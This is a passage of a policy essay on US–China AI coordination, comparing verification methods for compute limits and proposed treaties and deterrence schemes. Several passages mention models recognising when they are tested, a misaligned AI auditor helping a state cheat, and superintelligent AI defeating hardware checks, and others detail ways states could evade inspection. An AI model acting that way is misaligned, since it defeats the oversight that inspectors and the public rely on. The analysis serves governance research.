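If the report is right, a national security agency will support restraint when it sees a specific danger. The NSA may also have wanted to keep the findings for itself, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. A pause by two American companies would give defenders more time only if researchers elsewhere were not about to find the same weaknesses.

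Such findings would be a hard test for the channel with China. Banks and power grids in both countries use some of the same encryption methods, so a warning could protect both countries. But a description precise enough to help the other side fix a weakness would also help it attack systems that nobody has repaired yet.

### What other countries can do

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have included both the United States and China, but have not bound either country. Both signed the Bletchley declaration. In Paris in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain rejected. A year later, both the United States and China endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, though its commitments were general and voluntary.

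The summits' most useful results have been technical. They led to an international scientific report on AI safety and helped spread government institutes that test models. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Shared evidence can narrow disagreements about how dangerous the technology is. In race models, such disagreements are one reason cautious parties race anyway.

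Middle powers have more leverage through hardware than through diplomacy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. In principle, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could allow sales to the United States and China only if buyers accepted inspection.

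In practice they would find it very hard to put that condition to Washington. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American technology, so the US government has a say in where they are sold. The Netherlands has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. So far the supply chain has helped the United States carry out its own policy more than it has restrained both countries.

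Smaller steps are more realistic. Countries that host large data centres can require operators to find out who is renting their chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of bargaining separately with the great powers. On AI, they could pool money and experts to test American and Chinese models by the same standards. Neutral countries can also host talks when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad. In 2025, while the American and Chinese governments were holding no official talks on AI, Singapore brought together researchers from both countries and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research.

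## Engineering studies of how compliance could be checked

If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on a limit, each would have to satisfy itself that the other was keeping to it. Two reports work out how inspectors could do this by watching chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for a state that is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

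1. The operator of a data centre did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large jobs.
4. No large group of chips is missing from the declarations.

A state that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, the state will build a hidden data centre.

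### Finding the chips

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless the other consents. Each first declares where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors then visit the data centres, check the identities of a random sample of chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think this could start almost immediately, because it requires access but no new technology. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and a data centre full of them looks much like any other.

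Undeclared chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had used public records and satellite images to locate the buildings that house 15% of them. It could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no power to demand answers, so a treaty's inspectors should do much better. They would need to, because a secret project takes only a few thousand chips.

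If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years. Finishing the run in a year would therefore take about 8,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 11 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, so this one would be only just large enough to find.

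Better algorithms soon make the project much smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A state that wanted the model that 10²⁶ FLOP buys today would need:

| Start of the project | Training | Chips for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 3.7 MW |
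| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 | 1.2 MW |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |

Within a year, the project is too small for satellites to find reliably. The threefold estimate is from 2024, and AI that does research could speed up the decline. If the project could get newer chips, they would cut the power further, by about 1.6-fold a year.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors can check the declared chips by accounting for how their time was used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run takes 69 million of them. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 93% of the time, too little time is left to hide the run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors have to decide how much of such a gap to accept.

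Measurements from outside the chips can help show what kind of work they are doing. Training a model and running one draw power and move data in different patterns, though a state could disguise one as the other at some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once, while the chips are doing permitted work, and record the pattern. They would then ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

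Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work to confirm that it happened. The operator first gives them a digital fingerprint of every record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors then pick records at random, the operator produces the originals, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns the work to check whether the results match.

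Suppose 1% of the records conceal illicit work. Inspectors who check 300 records at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of these, because the probability that all 300 samples miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of samples needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number of records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

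These figures hold only if a cheating operator can't influence which records are sampled. An operator who knew the choice in advance could clean up those records, so the fingerprints have to be fixed before the sample is drawn. The two sides can also generate the random numbers together, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's. A record that the operator can't produce should count as a failure, because otherwise the operator could declare incriminating records lost and show the inspectors only honest ones.

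Even with a perfect draw, inspectors would check only the work that the operator recorded, so they still need the bookkeeping to rule out unrecorded work. They would also have to sample more heavily over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model. In the 100,000-chip data centre, 1% of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the limit. After two years of better algorithms, that would be enough to train the model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

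Honest operators would sometimes fail the test, because the same calculation can give slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order. If one honest sample in 1,000 fails to match, a batch of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one false alarm, so a mismatch should lead to more questions before any accusation. This problem may be shrinking, as Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier model's outputs exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

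### Keeping the operator's secrets

Re-running a developer's work requires its code and model weights, and states have often refused inspection for fear of losing secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" whose security both sides can confirm. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it knows that nobody has rigged the tests. The inspected side guards the exits and controls all communication with the outside. The cluster can take in a great deal of information but release very little, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail".

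Scher and Thiergart think such a facility could take years of collaboration to build, because each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips in the supply chain. Cankaya and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty with a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It takes a fingerprint of everything that passes and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

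The device makes the results of secret work much harder to smuggle out of the building, but it does not stop the work itself. It depends on guards and physical checks to ensure that there is no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that an operator could hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, which they consider the largest remaining gap. Exactly repeatable outputs would also help here, because inspectors could then spot small alterations.

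### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". States could in principle confirm all four claims with any one layer, and could use several in case one failed. Three layers rely on equipment and three on people.

The most detailed evidence would come from security features in the AI chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could sign a record of every job. But fast chips have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the relevant security technologies made by Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

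Network taps are separate devices that read the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers can design some versions for security instead of speed and add them to existing data centres. The most thorough version has to read all the traffic between chips, so manufacturers would need to redesign the hardware around the chips.

Sensors that measure power use or temperature are simpler and reveal less about the work, but they are also less precise. If inspectors can account for a data centre's power only to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected at a site with 100,000. Sensors therefore work best alongside re-running, which tests the declared records directly.

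Whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation. Employees would meet inspectors regularly in private, and informants could receive money or asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American programme that pays informants on financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Violations in large projects are the most likely to be reported. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. With 20 people the chance is 18%, and a state that vetted and watched its staff could reduce it further.

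Interviews might catch people who don't want to confess, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. Inspectors would ask only about agreed subjects, to protect other secrets. Scher lists research into better lie detection as a possible aid. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing such tools, because governments could abuse them.

The last layer is national intelligence, which includes informants, intercepted communications and hacking. It doesn't require the suspected state's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations this way. But countries without strong intelligence services would have to rely on those that have them, and a government may not want to reveal how it got its information.

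Two independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 75%. The three layers that rely on people are probably not fully independent, since a state that keeps its staff loyal and isolated weakens all three at once. Automation also weakens them, because a project run mostly by AI has fewer employees who might reveal a violation.

### Which rules inspectors could check

Rules differ in how much equipment a violation takes, and this largely decides how well inspectors can enforce them.

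| Subject of the rule | Main evidence | What a violation takes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chip counts, records and repeated samples | Thousands of chips today |
| Use of chips to run models | Location of model weights, and traffic in and out | Dozens to a few hundred chips |
| Safety practices | Tests of the deployed model, and logs of its safeguards | Skipping a test or switching off a filter |
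| Rate of AI-driven research | Code, experiments, staff and changes in capability | Often fewer than eight chips |

To check how a state runs a dangerous model, inspectors have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights in a few closely guarded and monitored data centres. A rule that chips may run models but not train them is easier to check. Operators could split the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry text but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors can confirm the wiring without seeing any code. But the distinction between running and training has become less useful, because much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model.

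Secure areas on a chip can help verify safety practices by showing that the model under test is the one the developer deploys. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Inspectors could also confirm that a required filter is switched on. Better inspection can't settle whether the filter and the tests are good enough, which is a scientific question. Evaluators embedded in a company are better placed to see whether staff follow its procedures.

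Research is the hardest of the four to check. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home car charger, compared with 11 megawatts for the secret training run. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

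Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want to test their ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could review the training code on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, including automated review of developers' code and full-time auditors like those who work at every American nuclear power plant. Criminal penalties would also deter many researchers and investors. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

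### Why pace is harder to check than size

Inspectors can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Pace is the change in capability over time, and compute is only one of its causes. If every run stays at 10²⁶ FLOP while algorithms improve threefold a year, developers obey the size limit, but after two years they have models that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If AI researchers raised the improvement to ninefold a year, the figure would be 81 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chip counts and the declared size of each run could be the same.

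Inspectors could test each new model instead, but tests are imprecise. Suppose an agreement allows developers to gain 5 points a quarter on some scale of capability, and each result can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. The measured gain between two tests can then be off by up to 20 points. A developer that gains 8 points a quarter exceeds the limit by 3 points each time, so inspectors who compare its latest result with its first need seven quarters to be sure it has broken the limit. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a developer could hide its strongest model from inspectors.

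Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work. When AI does the research, the models that write code and plan experiments run on the same chips that serve customers. A program could screen everything that models read and write for signs of such research, but only on chips that inspectors already monitor. AI researchers are easier to hide than human ones because anyone with a model's weights can copy it. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

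Some rules affect pace without requiring anyone to measure it. Under the waiting period of 60 to 90 days proposed in the United States, inspectors would need to establish only whether a given model did any research before a set date. They could check the records of the data centres that hold its weights. They would still have to decide which models are strong enough to trigger the rule, and they would miss any copy on undeclared chips.

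### Readiness and cost

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to develop.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising permitted work from power and traffic | High | Under 2 years |
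| Locating chips by the timing of signals | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Re-running samples in a trusted data centre | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Two years later, the shortest of these periods have passed, but no international inspection system exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters on chips, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, enforcement through hardware, and checks that preserve privacy.

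A lack of effort probably explains much of the delay. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. The research grants they mention came to $4.1 million in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million was expected to be announced in 2025. The total is at most $14.1 million, which is about what Anthropic has recently been spending on compute and infrastructure every three hours.

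Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. Nobody has built one yet, so experts have not tested whether they can defeat it. Equipping the world's data centres would be a much larger job, because accurate measurement might take one sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices in total. Using one per rack would be cheaper but more prone to error.

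Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which monitoring becomes more expensive as both sides add chips, because the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six within two years. With Gan's illustrative figures, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worth making. The figures rest on assumed values for what each country gains, but they show why a state might want to develop monitoring tools before negotiating.

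### Chip-location rules

American export controls provide the closest thing to a working programme. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the worked example, 8,000 of them would be less than 2% of the smuggled total.

Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act to make smuggling easier to detect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. In November, negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

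Inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips could all satisfy the requirement. With signals, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it and can't be in China. The reply is convincing only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it elsewhere.

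The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, Nvidia's representatives responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Its reported view is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's judgement that the method is technically straightforward and that protecting the keys is the difficult part.

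Rehman, who has no legal background, notices that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the chips to be there, which is another way to steer the sampling. The bill would also fall well short of what a treaty needs. It covers only exports, so China would learn nothing about chips in the United States, and a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

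### Hidden chips and scattered training

The most serious doubt concerns chips that were in unknown hands before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding these chips is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They are more optimistic about the other parts. Inspectors can monitor declared chips one by one, and so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them that states could track every new chip. If they did, the hidden stock would stop growing, and inspectors would have to search for it only once.

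How much a fixed stock of hidden chips matters depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a cheat will overtake everyone else, the hidden chips matter less each year as the monitored stock grows. If some level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, they matter more each year, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach that level. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't prevent this second kind of violation for ever. They see it as a way to find out what the newest models can do, and to prepare defences, before such models spread.

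Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, and they think a state might accept a 30% increase in cost to conceal the run. This is their main reason for tracking chips instead of buildings, since the developer would still have to obtain 100,000 chips. Using more sites also involves more builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project.

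Scher and Thiergart expect checks designed for human opponents to fail against superintelligent AI, which might find flaws in secure chips or new ways to manufacture them. Less capable AI could help both inspectors and cheats. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine a developer's code, follow up anything suspicious and then have their memories erased, which is impossible with human inspectors. But both states would have to trust the auditors, and a misaligned auditor might help a state cheat.

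Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Scher warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. If chips couldn't run without a licence, the licensing authority could disrupt other countries' economies by shutting them off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, and would exempt small-scale computing from inspection. This exemption protects privacy, but as algorithms improve, it could also allow a secret project to go undetected.

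## Proposed agreements and institutions compared

An agreement can be easy to inspect and still collapse. The race models, the record of past treaties and the engineering studies together suggest six things that a lasting one needs:

1. Enough participants. Anyone who could soon reach the frontier has to be inside, or the members will fear being overtaken.
2. A limit that others can observe, early enough to respond to a breach.
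3. Penalties larger than the gain from cheating, which the other parties would still want to impose after a breach.
4. Benefits for countries that would otherwise stay out, like the fund and the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol.
5. Revision, so that the limits keep up with better algorithms.
6. A rule for ending it. Without one, the parties may return to racing from a more dangerous position than the one they started in.

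Several proposals fill in these terms in more detail than Amodei's three steps do.

### A treaty against large training runs

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

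The treaty would give owners 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under seven months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

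An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. That should make it easier for the two countries to sign, but it weakens enforcement against them. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services and on "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Neither great power seems likely to keep that promise if its own territory were bombed.

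Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want the treaty to cover the whole world. They concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

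Part of the draft may also be out of date. It is meant to take effect before models can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. They would start with spying and covert interference, and physically attack data centres only if milder measures failed. The simplest version needs no treaty, because states already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks. A more developed version adds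 inspections, negotiations over which projects would provoke an attack, and data centres built away from cities.

The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would strike back. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nothing in AI development is as clear a line as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state would disable the dangerous project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building a bomb.

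Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to attack it requires detecting the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is far easier to hide. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms are as serious a problem as missed breakthroughs. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

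*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that fairly weak security at AI companies would help rival states monitor one another, but would also help thieves steal the models.

The threshold for sabotage is unclear, as is the evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten sabotage when a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. They think a vague threshold can be useful, since the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit. But nobody shuts down a country's power grid by accident, whereas a company could cross the line in AI research gradually, by automating one more task each month. Critics also fear that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks of crossing the line, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

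MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the threat outweighs the possible gain. The threat of sabotage may not meet this condition, because a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival destroy it, as Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and the rival has an 80% chance of stopping it. Trying has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries. To deter it, the rival would need a better than 90% chance of success or some further punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter, because a state that has to protect its project from attack makes slower progress and reveals its intentions.

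The threat of attack could start the war it is meant to prevent, because if each government thinks the other is about to attack its data centres, both have a reason to strike first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could be enough to prompt strikes, and that nobody knows how a state would respond to being struck. It is also unclear whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

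Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race, not from their proposal. They have a point, since states could attack one another's projects even if nobody had written a theory of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expects a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Still, a doctrine that treats strikes on data centres as normal could make leaders more willing to order them. The threat of sabotage seems more useful for supporting an agreement with inspections than for replacing one.

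### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The proposal presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They first stop large-scale AI research for about six months (*AI 2040 transparency plan*), then resume it under common rules. The project also considered a complete halt, but expects that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within about a decade (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*).

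Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their algorithms and training code but keep their model weights secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that this removes the need for a global regulator. Each country could have its own regulator, see what the others allow and negotiate until the rules match. Companies would also have less reason to race, because rivals could copy any improvement at once. For the same reason, they would have less reason to do safety research, so governments would have to subsidise it.

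Openness would help secret projects too. The author estimates that they could use about 38% of all progress, compared with 7% if companies kept their algorithms as secret as possible. In exchange, the public and wider government would see about 90% of the information relevant to safety, instead of almost none.

The United States and China would both build far more compute during the slowdown. Under what the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each would put its new data centres within reach of the other's army, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each side would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on a reserve of chips, divided to match the balance before the agreement.

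In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries, not convenient pieces of land. He also thinks a false alarm could tempt either side to seize or destroy the exposed data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson questions whether the victim of a breach would carry out the threat. A country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres too, so the fear of losing everything, which stops a nuclear power from attacking, would here stop a country from punishing. On the plan's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. If only the reserves survived, they would have 80% and 8%. Punishing an American breach would therefore reduce China's compute from over half of America's to a tenth.

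Another reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy compute, but not how they would make decisions. If American regulators considered an algorithm safe and Chinese regulators considered it dangerous, negotiation might not resolve the disagreement.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades badly in its first ten years, and puts the chance of a secret project overtaking it at around 20%. The post also gives a 95% chance of a "great future" if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown. If the plan instead broke down half the time, and the world then did no better than with no slowdown, the chance of a great future would be about 58%. These are guesses by someone who helped write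 the plan, but they show that even its supporters expect much of the benefit to depend on the plan lasting.

### Joint projects and inspectorates

A more radical way to stop rivals racing is to have them build one system together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with the benefits divided among its members. They left the rules for enforcing its monopoly to later work.

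Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives a less obvious reason for a joint system. Even if every AI system did exactly what its developers wanted, two of them could fail to reach a bargain. One might have learned to reject offers it considers unfair, including some that the other considers generous. More intelligent systems would not necessarily avoid this, since there may be several reasonable ideas of fairness and no neutral way to choose between them. To reduce the risk, developers could build a single system or train separate ones to be compatible.

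Either solution requires the two sides to divide the gains. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100 in total. A race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. Otherwise, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the follower 30%. The race is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 20 = 36 to the leader and 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4 to the follower. If a joint project removes the danger, any division that gives the leader between 36 and 96 is better for both than racing, so they could still disagree widely over the split. The leader prefers an equal share to a race only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 12%.

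The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks today's developers may find it easier to agree than their more capable successors would later, because today's developers can't yet tell which arrangement would favour them. The Baruch Plan illustrates the risk of waiting, since by 1946 both sides knew which of them would benefit from each order of steps.

An inspectorate requires much less of its members. Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency that would test models and accredit national regulators, together with an agreement to sell the best chips only to countries that accept oversight. Withholding chips is easy to impose as a penalty, and access to them gives buyers a reason to join. But this works only while the members control the supply, and China is trying to make its own chips.

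### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries without frontier developers could begin coordinating before the United States and China are ready. In one design, France, Britain and the European Union would found an organisation that any country could join. It would make decisions quickly, like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put its members' heavy industry under a common authority in the 1950s. Members would move most of their frontier compute into a few secure sites and adjust the limits on that compute as the technology changed. Each member would also keep its own means of stopping a dangerous project, from shared off-switches to an attack as a last resort. It would announce roughly what would lead it to act.

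A coalition of middle powers lacks the most important participants. Strict limits on French and British developers would do little to slow American or Chinese ones, and a European threat to attack an American data centre is not credible. The middle powers' role in chipmaking also gives them little leverage over Washington in practice.

Countries that join an AI agreement early could avoid binding themselves for nothing by having its limits take effect only once enough others have joined. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. The threshold for an AI agreement could be signatures from countries with, say, 90% of advanced chips. Until then, members could train inspectors and test methods on their own data centres, so that a working organisation would already exist if a serious accident led the United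 States or China to reconsider.

### The case against strong coordination

Rival developers check one another's power, at least while they remain closely matched, and a global authority would remove that check. Under MIRI's draft treaty, two governments would control who may train a large model anywhere in the world. The treaty's technical body could authorise training runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, and only the United States and China could veto its decisions. The voting rules would not stop the two from exempting themselves while holding everyone else to the ban. They could also lawfully bomb newcomers, which would make their monopoly harder to challenge than one created by competition.

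Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Whether they are right depends on how the race would end. A two-country authority would concentrate power more than competition does if the leading developers stay within a few months of one another. But if recursive self-improvement gives one developer a lead that nobody can close, competition would also end in a monopoly, which would be less accountable than the two-country authority.

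The objection also applies more to some measures than to others. Several critics called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that description. A register of large chip clusters affects few people's private lives. Tracking researchers from job to job is much more intrusive, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* opposes surveillance of researchers even as a defence against secret projects.

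**Delay.** About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI could help prevent some of those deaths. If it would save 5 million lives a year, a ten-year delay would result in 50 million more deaths, equal to 0.6% of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 3.7 points.

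Many experts put the risk at 10% or more, and anyone who agrees with them can accept either figure if the delay removes enough of the risk. Someone who puts it at 1% should reject a ten-year delay in the second case, even if it removed the risk completely. The draft treaty allows exemptions for medical AI, which would reduce the harm done by a delay.

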